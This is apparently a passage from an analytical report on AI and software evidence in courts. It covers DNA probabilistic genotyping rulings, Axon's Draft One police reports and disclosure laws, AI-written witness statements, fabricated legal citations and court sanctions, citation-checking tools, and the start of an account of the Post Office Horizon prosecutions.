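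A federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence that year in a case where six biological relatives had used the same comforter. NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a summary by a defense lawyers' association that supported the defendant, says the judge found gaps in the laboratory's capability and faulted the government for not giving the laboratory facts it needed. The government appealed. Because relatives share many alleles, the ruling shows why a judge needs to know about the sample as well as the program.

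In March 2026, another federal appeals court approved TrueAllele. Police in Pennsylvania had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's ID, and the state laboratory could not say whether his DNA was on it. Bove (2026) reports in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* that TrueAllele gave a ratio of 11.5 trillion in favor of Anderson being a contributor. Cybergenetics then ran the same data through five unaffiliated programs and got similar ratios. This agreement is good evidence against a coding error specific to TrueAllele, but it would not reveal contamination in the sample.

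Anderson's lawyers had access to the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, a computer running TrueAllele, and about 27,000 other DNA profiles. Unlike the New Jersey court in *Pickett*, Bove ruled that they did not also need the source code. Given this access, a defense team with the time and expertise could have run many of the tests that Abebe and colleagues recommend.

Bove was less careful with the numbers. He wrote that a "positive" likelihood ratio supports the hypothesis that the target's DNA is present, but any ratio above zero is positive, and only a ratio above 1 supports that hypothesis. He also repeated the company founder's estimate that the chance of error in this case was about one in 146 trillion. Nobody has run that many comparisons, so the figure must depend on the model that the defense was challenging. The founder had also cited a 2014 study, *TrueAllele Casework on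 Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence*, by Perlin, Dormer and colleagues. Bove says it found a false-positive rate of 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

One of Anderson's experts had seen TrueAllele's source code under a protective order in an earlier case, *United States v. Ellis*. Bove noted that Anderson had not asked for relief from that order so that the expert could use anything he had found. *Ellis* ended in a guilty plea, so no appeals court reviewed the order giving the defense access to the code. In New York, by contrast, the judge released the Forensic Statistical Tool's code, which let other defendants use what one expert had found.

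Bove wrote that cross-examination at trial was the right time to raise any remaining flaws in TrueAllele. Anderson had already pleaded guilty, so there was no trial.

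## Police reports and witness statements drafted with AI

Courts receive a police report drafted with AI as the officer's own account, and often nobody can find out which sentences the software wrote. The defense therefore may not know there is software to ask about, whereas a DNA program's result is labeled as the work of a program.

### From body camera to signed report

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, announced a drafting tool called Draft One in April 2024. It runs on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI platform, according to Popular Science's *Utah bill would require cops to disclose AI-authored police reports*.

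The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, described how Axon's Draft One works in a July 2025 investigation based on Axon's manuals and police department records. The software uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn the dialogue recorded by an officer's camera into a narrative. It does not use the video. The draft contains bracketed placeholders, which the officer can replace with observations or simply delete. After editing, the officer signs an acknowledgment that Draft One generated the report and that the text matches the officer's recollection, then pastes the report into the department's records.

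The software's best-known mistake was a draft report in which a police officer in Heber City, Utah, turned into a frog. *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing on a television during the call. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) calls this the safest kind of error, because nobody could miss it. A worse error would be a report that a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he had reached "toward" it. Reaching toward a waistband is ambiguous, but reaching into it suggests a gun and could justify a search or a shooting.

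Other errors come from what the audio leaves out. EFF warns that a person who says "yeah" only to show he is listening might appear to have confessed. The draft will also omit a shrug unless somebody mentioned it aloud. The software may add false details too. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, said they had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene.

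Officers are supposed to correct errors in the AI's draft, but they read it before writing anything themselves, and wrong AI advice misled mock jurors most when they saw it first. Two officers who generate reports from the same conversation could also get the same mistake, and a prosecutor might think each had confirmed the other's account.

### How a report affects a case

Jurors may never see the police report, because federal hearsay rules, and similar state ones, generally stop prosecutors from using an officer's written observations as evidence against a defendant. But prosecutors read the report when they decide what to charge, and judges may rely on it when they approve an arrest or keep someone in jail. The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson writes in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that the report is often the only official record of an incident.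 Most defendants plead guilty, so many officers are never cross-examined about their reports. Kate Chatfield, who heads the California Public Defenders Association, said in a California State Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

At trial, an officer who has forgotten the details can reread the report to refresh their memory. If that doesn't work, Rule 803(5) may let the officer read the report aloud to the jury, provided the officer wrote or adopted it while the events were fresh and it accurately reflects what the officer knew. An officer who signs an AI draft has adopted it, so a sentence that software wrote could reach the jury as the officer's recollection.

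The defense mainly uses the report to impeach witnesses, which means attacking their credibility, often by showing that they gave a different account earlier.

### Cross-examination without the first draft

Suppose an officer's report describes a suspect reaching "into" his waistband, but the officer testifies at trial that the suspect reached "toward" it. If the officer typed the report himself, the defense lawyer can ask him whether the report or the testimony is wrong. If he used Draft One, he can answer that the software produced the word and he missed it. Jurors would probably forgive carelessness more readily than dishonesty. The lawyer can point out that the officer signed the report as accurate and ask what else he missed, but cannot find out whether his explanation is true.

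The first draft would show whether the officer or the software wrote "into", so an honest officer would have as much reason as the defendant to want it. If the draft contained "toward", the officer made the change, and his explanation is false. If it contained "into", he is telling the truth about the software, but the jury learns that he signed the report without checking it carefully.

A lawyer can also compare the report with the body-camera footage, which will expose many transcription errors even without the AI draft. But a case may depend on something the officer smelled, or saw outside the camera's frame. The draft would at least show whether that detail came from the software or from the officer.

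EFF found that Draft One did not keep its drafts, which disappeared when the officer closed the window. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgment, but not what the officer had changed. At a product roundtable, an Axon manager said that drafts were not kept "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". A colleague added that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version of a report.

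EFF replied that a Draft One report has two authors, unlike a word-processor draft, which has one. This is the better argument because an officer's discarded wording is usually an earlier attempt at the same account. The AI's text is a separate account of the recording, and a court can learn something from the officer's changes to it.

Even finding out which reports had used the software could be hard. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, which puts a disclosure in every such report, searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Axon tracked the reports internally and exported the data for a Colorado department that was struggling to answer a journalist's request.

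A question-and-answer document from Axon (2025) describes a program for analyzing the edits officers make to Draft One text. Axon keeps the findings indefinitely after removing identifying details. The findings might show how much officers usually change, but they would not help a lawyer determine whether the officer or the software wrote a particular sentence.

### Effects on time and accuracy

Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, has said that Draft One could free up 25% of an officer's time, according to Techdirt's *police reports* page. *No Man's Hand* (Ian Adams and colleagues, 2024), a randomized trial with 85 patrol officers and 755 reports, found that AI assistance made no significant difference to how long reports took. A comparison covering about 6,000 reports over a year gave the same result. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also found no significant time savings in their own trial.

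Other departments have told EFF or Axon that they save a lot of time. Both results could be right, because the time saved depends partly on how carefully officers check the draft, and those who sign it unread will save the most.

There is less evidence about accuracy. Axon has said that in its own blind comparison, reviewers rated Draft One narratives as equal to or better than officers' own for completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence. A report could do well on those measures and still get facts wrong, such as where a man put his hand. For a better test, researchers could stage encounters, have officers write them up with and without the software, and count the false statements left in the signed reports. Departments could also have measured how often officers corrected the software's mistakes if they had been able to keep the drafts.

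### Disclosure and retention laws

Utah became the first state to require disclosure of AI use in police reports when the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), S.B. 180, took effect in May 2025. California followed with SB 524, now *Penal Code section 13663*, which took effect in January 2026.

| | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in the report | A disclaimer that it contains AI-generated content | A set sentence disclosing the use of AI, and the name of every program used |
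| What the officer certifies | Having read and reviewed the report for accuracy | Having reviewed the report, and that its facts are true and correct |
| First AI draft | No duty to keep it | The agency must keep it as long as the final report |
| Audit trail | None required | Who used the AI, and any footage it worked from |

EFF supported the California law because judges and defense lawyers could use the first draft to see what the officer had changed. During the debate, EFF had argued that if the bill passed, police could not lawfully use Draft One as it was then designed. Departments that already used the tool, including the Fresno department described by KVPR (2025), had less than three months to prepare between the governor's signature and the law's start date.

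The California law still leaves a gap because it requires the agency to keep only the first draft. An officer who dislikes that draft might generate two more and use the third. Comparing all three could show whether the software had interpreted the same audio differently each time. EFF had complained that nobody could check this.

The law also provides that a draft is not an "officer's statement". That is fair to officers, who should not have to answer for errors the AI introduced. But it means that a defense lawyer probably can't present the draft as the officer's earlier, inconsistent account, and would instead have to ask why the officer changed it.

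The law's definition of AI covers software that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not apply when an officer types a few notes into an ordinary chatbot. The section also sets no penalty for losing a draft, so a defendant would have to persuade a judge to impose one under the general disclosure rules.

In 2026 the Utah Legislature considered another bill, *S.B. 205*, which would have required each agency's policy to state which of the software's safeguards officers had to use and which they could switch off. One safeguard that Axon has offered inserts an obviously wrong sentence into the draft, which an officer who reads the draft should notice and remove. A lawyer who knew that a department had turned this off could ask the officer about it. The state Senate passed the bill 28–0 in February, but the House returned it in March without passing it, according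 to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

Some prosecutors have acted without waiting for a law. The King County office told police in 2024 that it would not accept any narrative produced with AI, though it hoped the tools would become reliable enough. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that the Maricopa County Attorney's Office in Arizona, which covers Phoenix, emailed police agencies in November 2026 about disclosing AI in their narratives. Police have a strong reason to comply because they need prosecutors to take their cases. But prosecutors cannot reject an AI-written report if nobody tells them AI wrote it.

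### Immigration agents and ChatGPT

Discovering that AI drafted a report can depend on luck, as a federal case in Chicago shows. In 2025, journalists and protesters sued over the force that immigration agents had used against them (*Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*). Judge Sara Ellis compared the agents' reports with their body-camera footage and found that the two often did not match. In a footnote to her November 2025 opinion, she described footage of an agent giving ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, then asking it to write the narrative for a report.

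Ellis wrote that using ChatGPT in this way further undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports were inaccurate. ChatGPT had much less information than Draft One would have had. Without a recording of what anyone said, any details it added to the narrative would have been guesses.

The agent's camera had recorded him using AI to draft the report. If he had done so later with the camera off, the plaintiffs would have known only that the report did not match the video, and they could have blamed the mismatch on bad memory or dishonesty. California's law would not have helped them, because it applies only to state and local agencies.

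### Statements written for victims and witnesses

In England and Wales, a victim can describe the effects of a crime to the sentencing judge in a victim personal statement. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes how a police officer used Microsoft Copilot to produce one in the case of Jerome Gibson, who had pleaded guilty to offenses including inflicting grievous bodily harm and threatening someone with a blade. The officer uploaded the victim's interview transcript and asked for a statement that met the "higher harm category for sentencing". The officer also quoted the sentencing guideline and told Copilot that the goal was "the highest sentence and the most tear-jerking" statement possible.

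Gibson received 44 months in prison. He sought permission to appeal, partly because prosecutors had relied on an AI-written statement. Dolan and Hill do not explain how his side learned about it. In September 2026, the Court of Appeal called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and ruled that nobody should ever rely on such a statement in a criminal case, but it did not change his sentence. The sentencing judge had apparently recognized the statement as rhetoric and used only two facts from it, both of which were also in the victim's interview: that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that she feared he meant to kill her.

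The judge could discount the emotional language without knowing where it came from. An invented fact written in the same plain style as the true ones would have been much harder to spot, and someone would have had to check the interview to find it. Without the prompts, the court would have had a moving statement based on a real interview, but not the best evidence of what the officer had intended.

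Dolan and Hill argue that the fault lay in corrupting the evidence, and that AI was incidental. English police officers may write a statement from what a witness tells them, and lawyers often help with drafting. The statement must still reflect the witness's own uninfluenced evidence, and the witness must read it, or hear it read, and adopt it as true. Using software only to tidy a witness's grammar could meet those conditions, but asking it for a statement that would secure the highest possible sentence could not.

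Witnesses also use AI themselves. In *R v FGD* (2026), a prosecution witness used AI to generate challenging questions about the witness's account and suggested answers. The trial judge halted the case. The Court of Appeal overturned that decision but warned that such preparation can amount to coaching, which English law prohibits, according to Bond Solon's *Court of Appeal warns that AI use by witnesses…*. Cross-examination works partly because witnesses have not rehearsed their answers, but they can now rehearse at home with a chatbot, without a lawyer present who would know that this is forbidden.

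Correction can be slow even when AI is used openly. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reported that after Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage incident in Arizona, Pelkey's family made an AI video of him addressing the court. Everyone at the 2025 sentencing knew that the words were not Pelkey's. In 2026, an appeals court ordered a new sentencing because the video was unreliable, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… you think?*.

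Nobody knows how many AI-written statements reach English courts. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. The problems included AI-generated witness statements and false case law. The bureau searched published judgments, so it could not have counted statements that nobody questioned. Most criminal sentencings in England also do not produce a published judgment.

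In June 2026, police forces were under orders to pause the use of AI in court statements, after several had adopted commercial tools without a full assessment (IBTimes UK, *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, 2026). In October, the Civil Justice Council recommended that witnesses of fact, as well as experts, declare their use of AI (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*, 2026). Dolan and Hill suggest adding a line to the declaration of truth that witnesses already sign.

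A declaration would prompt honest witnesses to say they had used AI, and the other side could then ask how. It would help less with an officer like the one in Gibson's case, who would have had to report his or her own misconduct. The civil recommendation would not cover criminal cases like Gibson's, and neither that recommendation nor Utah's law would give the other side the prompts.

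## Who catches fabricated citations, and what sanctions achieve

Anyone who can search published court decisions can check a citation in a legal filing. The citation remains in the filing, whereas the first draft of an AI-written police report may no longer exist by the time anyone thinks to ask for it.

### What a reader has to check

A citation such as *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993) gives the names of the parties, the volume, series and page where the printed decision begins, the page that supports the lawyer's point, and the court and year. If someone invented the case, looking up the volume and page will normally turn up nothing, or a decision between different parties.

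*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton study, sorts the citation errors in court filings into five kinds: the case doesn't exist, its name doesn't match its citation, the page number is wrong, the quotation differs from the original, or the case is real and correctly cited but doesn't support the point. A lookup catches the first two, but someone has to open the decision to catch the others. Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a real case cited for a false proposition will pass a database search, and perhaps a quick skim if the case is on a related subject.

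Even looking up a case in a legal database can mislead. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel punished two New York lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and attached one of the fake cases to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases, added the full text of that case, with links to other fake cases. Both databases removed it within days.

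### Who noticed

In that case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger had sued the airline over a knee injury. Avianca's lawyers noticed the problem and told the judge that they could not find several of the cases the passenger's lawyers had cited. When Castel ordered the passenger's lawyers to supply copies, they filed text that ChatGPT had made up.

Opponents have since caught many fabricated citations. In *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a mortgage appeal described in the New York State Bar Association's survey of rulings, *Beyond the Mirage* (2026), the bank's lawyers found six invented cases in the borrower's opening brief. In England, *R (Ayinde) v Haringey* (2025) began when a council's lawyers asked a barrister for copies of five cases she had cited and she could not produce them. The court heard it together with a claim against Qatar National Bank, in which 18 of the 45 authorities did not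 exist and the judge had raised the problem.

A more recent fake citation in an English case came to light only through disclosure. In April 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offense he had allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written reasons referred three times to *R v J*, a decision that does not exist, and the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the CPS sent the reasons to the boy's lawyers on October 7, less than two weeks before a High Court hearing, and the lawyers found the fake. It apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search.

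The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but let her decision stand. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that they found the principles she attributed to *R v J* were not wrong in law. The CPS had already admitted that year to citing AI-invented cases in an extradition appeal. It also had a rule that a person must check AI output, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), an account of the case in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес.

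In other cases, the opponents missed the fakes. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court discovered that 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated. It fined the lawyer $10,000 but refused to make him pay the other side's fees, because the other side had apparently learned of the problem from the court.

UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a similar failure in *Landberg v. City of New York* (2026), an appeal by a woman who tripped on a loose brick. While preparing for argument, the judges found at least three apparently fictitious cases in her brief and ten more that it misrepresented. Judge Hector LaSalle asked the landowner's lawyer why he had not raised these problems. The city's lawyer said she had concentrated on the part of the brief about the city. LaSalle said it was saddening that the other side "didn't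 read it for whatever reason, didn't check it".

The defendants in *Landberg* had won in the trial court and won again on appeal. A lawyer with a strong case can answer a weak brief without reading every decision it cites, and a client may not want to pay for the extra hours. The government also missed the errors in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche* (2026), where about half the cases in a brief did not exist or came from a different court than the brief claimed. UIC Law Library notes that lawyers have no general duty to check an opponent's filings for errors. Judges increasingly expect it anyway, and a Texas federal court said in 2025 that it expects all parties to report such errors.

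A fabricated citation does the most harm when the judge relies on it. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two nonexistent decisions. Busy judges often sign orders written by the winning side, so a fake citation in a draft can become part of a ruling without anyone else researching the law. The wife's lawyer pointed out the fakes on appeal, and the appeals court threw out the order and fined the husband's lawyer $2,500.

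Judges have also introduced errors. Cronkite News reports that Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in July 2025 after a lawyer told him it contained fabricated quotations and misstated decisions. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi retracted an order containing false information from Perplexity, an AI search tool. He blamed a clerk, and the order had not gone through his court's usual review. The losing party has a strong reason to check a judge's citations, but the winner does not, and later courts may rely on the ruling.

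Opponents often point out fabricated citations and judges sometimes find them, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), which gives no figures for either. A count based on rulings would miss the fakes that nobody caught and those that the filer quietly withdrew after an opponent spotted them. Opponents who cannot afford a lawyer are also less likely to catch a fake. Liu and colleagues note that free databases are incomplete and that commercial ones can charge up to $100 per search. If neither side has a lawyer, the judge may be the only person able to check.

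### From fines to lost cases

American judges mostly punish fake citations with powers that predate AI. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their position. An opponent who wants a Rule 11 penalty must first show the filer the motion and give them 21 days to withdraw the faulty filing. This removes a fake citation with little effort, but it lets the filer escape punishment. A judge can also act without a motion, but cannot then award the opponent's fees under Rule 11.

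Judges can go further under their inherent authority, a general power to control their own proceedings that they can normally use only after finding bad faith. They used both powers cautiously at first. Castel imposed a $5,000 fine in *Mata*, and in April 2025 a New York magistrate judge found that penalties usually fell between $1,500 and $5,000.

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a lawyer defending Alabama prison officials added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them, and the prisoner's lawyers found that they were fabricated. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also required them to give her order to their other clients and to the opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases. She reasoned that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers, because there were already so many similar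 cases.

Courts have since imposed a wide range of penalties, some of which fall on the client.

| Penalty | Example | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's legal fees | $95,000 in *Couvrette*, an Oregon dispute over a winery, apparently the largest by June 2026 | The lawyers |
| Removal from the case | Three lawyers in *Billups* (Mississippi, 2026) | The lawyers, and a client who must replace them |
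| Professional discipline | Public censure in *Matter of Zareh* (New York) | The lawyer |
| Loss of the case | Judgment against the defendant in *Flycatcher* (New York, 2026) | The client |
| Loss of the appeal | Dismissal in *Ibach v. Stewart* (Alabama, 2026) | The client |

Judges disagree about how severe sanctions should be. In *McCarthy v. DEA* (2026), the majority of a federal appeals panel only reprimanded a lawyer who had been cavalier about his errors, because the court had never warned lawyers about unverified AI research. A dissenting judge thought lawyers needed no warning. In England, the court in *Ayinde* warned that penalties range from a public rebuke to contempt proceedings and referral to the police. It referred the lawyers to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings.

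Lawyers can no longer plausibly claim they had never heard of AI inventing cases, but some have relied on products they are supposed to be able to trust. Research tools that retrieve real legal documents before writing an answer still gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries in a 2025 study. UNC Law Library cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 decision of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, as an example of the problem. Lawyers who pay for a research tool may be less inclined to open the decisions it cites.

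Fee awards may do more to encourage opponents to check citations than to deter offenders. Bloomberg Government reports that opponents have learned to ask for the cost of contesting a filing tainted by AI. An Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that had found their fake citations. The *Noland* court reinforced this incentive by awarding nothing to opponents who had missed the fakes. Orders that require a lawyer to tell other judges about a penalty also improve detection, because those judges then know whose citations to check.

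### Why the count fell in 2026

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches in Paris, has kept a database of these cases since April 2025. It held 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and the fourth quarter had 117 by that date. The first drop is small enough to be chance, but the 19% fall from the first quarter to the third probably is not.

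Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions from dozens of countries and is strongest on the United States. It normally includes a case only if a court found, or implied, that a party relied on invented material. Fewer new entries could therefore mean that people are filing fewer fakes, that courts are noticing or mentioning fewer of them, or that the database is not up to date.

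Delay probably accounts for much of the apparent fall in the fourth quarter. At the pace of its first 54 days, the quarter would end with about 200 cases, barely half the third quarter's total, and lawyers and chatbots are unlikely to have improved that much in a few weeks. In October, *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reported 1,264 entries for 2026. By late November, the first three quarters alone had 1,273, so at least a few earlier cases had probably been added late. Delay is a weaker explanation for the earlier decline, since Charlotin had months to find the cases from spring. But he told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that keeping up the database was "starting to feel a bit too much", so his effort may have varied.

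Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. The Princeton study is the best evidence against that explanation. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting tasks, based on real filings, to eight successive versions of free ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of citations from the earliest versions were fake or had the wrong name. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would contain at least one such error about 74% of the time, if errors were independent.

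However, GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so the study cannot rule out an improvement in the models people used in 2026. Courts also usually rule weeks or months after someone files a fake, so a fall in the third quarter could reflect tools that people began using in the spring. Charlotin's explanation is plausible for wholly invented cases, which a chatbot can avoid by searching a database before it answers.

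There is less evidence that sanctions deter lawyers from citing fakes. About 90% of the 712 decisions in the database in December 2025 came from that year, well after the publicity over *Mata*. The use of AI was also growing, so these figures do not show that penalties had no effect. But some lawyers continued after an opponent had caught them. The borrower's lawyer in *LeTennier* kept citing fakes, reaching a total of 23. When the judge in *Flycatcher* ordered a lawyer to explain why she should not sanction him, he included more fakes in his response. In *Billups*, a junior lawyer who had attended a course on AI ethics drafted at least ten filings with false material, despite her firm's new policy.

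If fear of punishment were driving the decline, lawyers should account for a shrinking share of cases, because they have a license to lose and are more likely to read about sanctions. In October 2025, Cronkite News counted 189 self-represented people among 324 American cases in the database, or 58%. By June 2026, the share was about 60% of 1,058 cases. Growing use of chatbots by people without lawyers could explain this small increase. In the United Kingdom, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), which includes suspected cases, lists 64% of its entries under self-represented people and 18% under lawyers. Many self-represented people may never have heard of the sanctions meant to deter them.

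The least comforting explanation is that errors have become harder to see. In February 2026, a federal appeals court said the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Demir found that 933 of the database's 2,203 entries in October involved a real authority cited for something it did not support. Charlotin's count includes such errors when a court finds them, but courts probably find a smaller share of them than of invented cases.

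*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, shows how an obvious error can turn into a subtle one. In January 2026, the defendants complained that the other side had filed a brief with made-up quotations and made-up statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI and filed a correction the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The defendants caught that too, but they already knew where to look. Better models may have reduced the number of invented cases much more than the amount of false law in court filings.

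### Software that checks citations

If AI can write citations faster than people can check them, courts might use AI to check them. To test this, Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were common. They inserted errors into half of the excerpts and added 300 AI-written summaries of decisions that they had checked by hand. They ran their AI checker on 390 of these 1,300 items. The checker extracts each citation, looks it up in the free database CourtListener, searches the web if necessary, and reads the decision. It keeps a list of what it has confirmed and stops after 30 steps.

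The share of errors it caught depended heavily on the type of error and on the model running it.

| Error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B, a small free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Name does not match the citation | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 79% | 31% |
| Case does not support the point | 83% | 60% | 46% |
| Wrong page | 53% | 19% | 19% |

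Page errors were the hardest to catch, partly because free copies of decisions often lack the official page numbers. The perfect scores on nonexistent cases may overstate how well the software works, because the researchers made those citations by using series of law reports that do not exist. A citation fabricated by a chatbot usually names a real series and looks more convincing.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Only 41% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained an error, either inserted or already in the original brief. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, was correct in 76% of its flags but found only 63% of the errors. In real briefs with fewer errors, a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

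Some false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database, which lacked about 10% of the real citations. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of those missing citations, and Gemini flagged two-thirds. At these rates, a brief with 40 real citations would have about four missing from the database, and GPT-5 would wrongly flag one of them. A court that punished a lawyer because of such a flag would be trusting unchecked software output, the same mistake made by lawyers who file fabricated citations. A clerk could still use the software to decide which citations to look up first. It also found more than ten typing errors that the briefs' authors had missed.

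Newer models still struggle to recognize when no suitable authority exists. Demir gave ten models passages from court opinions, with the description of a cited case's holding removed, and asked them to choose the right holding from a list. In 1,670 of 5,314 passages, the right holding was not on the list, so the correct answer was "none". Six generative models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. Most were inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones might do better.

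Demir also tested models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding 30% of the time and answered "none" in 26% of the passages where the right holding was available. Accepting the best generative model's answer only when a second model agreed halved its wrong citations. A lawyer would review the passages where the models disagreed, which is a sensible use of time if there are not too many.

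In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson suggest that courts screen documents at filing and give the public free access to official versions of decisions. Canada already has a free national database, and its judges can reasonably expect people without lawyers to look up a case. Screening would also protect parties whose opponents have no reason to check.

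### Certification and disclosure rules

Many courts have instead asked filers to certify their work. In 2023, soon after the fabricated citations in *Mata* came to light, a federal judge in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Later rules have put more emphasis on checking and less on whether anyone used AI.

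In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A Texas proposal, as Demir summarizes it, would treat a signature on a filing as a statement that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. New York's new Part 161 allows lawyers to use AI without disclosing it. It also offers a model rule, which each judge can choose whether to adopt, requiring lawyers to "independently ensure" that their filings contain no fictitious material.

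The Texas wording addresses the subtler errors more directly because it mentions quotations and holdings. Florida's phrase "accurately cited" could rule out citing a real case for a point it does not support, but a lawyer could argue that it means only that the name, volume and page are right. The Texas text also has a gap, since someone who badly misreads a real decision has not necessarily fabricated its holding.

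These rules add little to the duty lawyers already accept under Rule 11 or its state equivalents. A lawyer who signs a brief without reading the cases will probably sign a certificate without reading them. The rules do give the fair warning that the judges in *McCarthy* thought was missing, and make it harder for an offender to plead ignorance. The rules may help self-represented people more, if the court puts the warning on the form they have to fill in and tells them where to look up a case for free.

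Requiring filers to disclose their use of AI could prompt opponents to check those briefs more closely. But as AI becomes part of ordinary research and writing software, nearly every filing would carry the same notice, and opponents would learn to ignore it. The requirement would also bring suspicion on careful lawyers who disclose honestly, which careless lawyers could avoid by not disclosing.

A more demanding rule would require a working link to each cited decision in a public database. The filer would have to find the case before citing it, and the opponent could open it with one click. Asking for copies is less reliable, since the lawyers in *Mata* responded to that request by filing fake opinions. A link would not prove that a decision supports the argument, and many decisions are still missing from the free databases. But with links, lawyers like those in *Landberg* would have little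 excuse for not reading an opponent's cases.

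## The Post Office prosecutions and the presumption that computers work

Sub-postmasters accused of theft because of Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, could not check its figures the way a lawyer can look up a doubtful citation. The records that could show a fault belonged to the Post Office, which was prosecuting the sub-postmasters, and to its supplier, Fujitsu. Horizon did not use AI, but the convictions based on its figures are the largest documented failure of adversarial testing of computer evidence.

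The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, estimated that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. He saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result.

### How a shortfall became a conviction

Sub-postmasters ran most post office branches as self-employed agents. At the end of each accounting period, they counted their cash and stock and compared the total with Horizon's figure. If the branch held less than Horizon showed, the Post Office normally demanded the difference.

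Some subpostmasters paid the shortfall from their savings. Others, who could not pay or did not believe the figure, signed accounts showing money they did not have so that they could start the next accounting period. That was false accounting, itself a crime, and prosecutors could then argue that anyone who hid a shortfall had probably stolen the money. The Post Office brought most of the cases itself, with its own investigators and lawyers, so the supposed victim also decided what to investigate and what to disclose. Many defendants pleaded guilty.

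### From section 69 to the presumption

When the Post Office began installing Horizon, English law still required prosecutors to show that a computer worked. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a document produced by a computer could not be used to prove a fact unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

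The test was easier to pass than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords let a store detective testify that the tills were working properly, because a witness familiar with a computer's operation did not have to be a computer expert.

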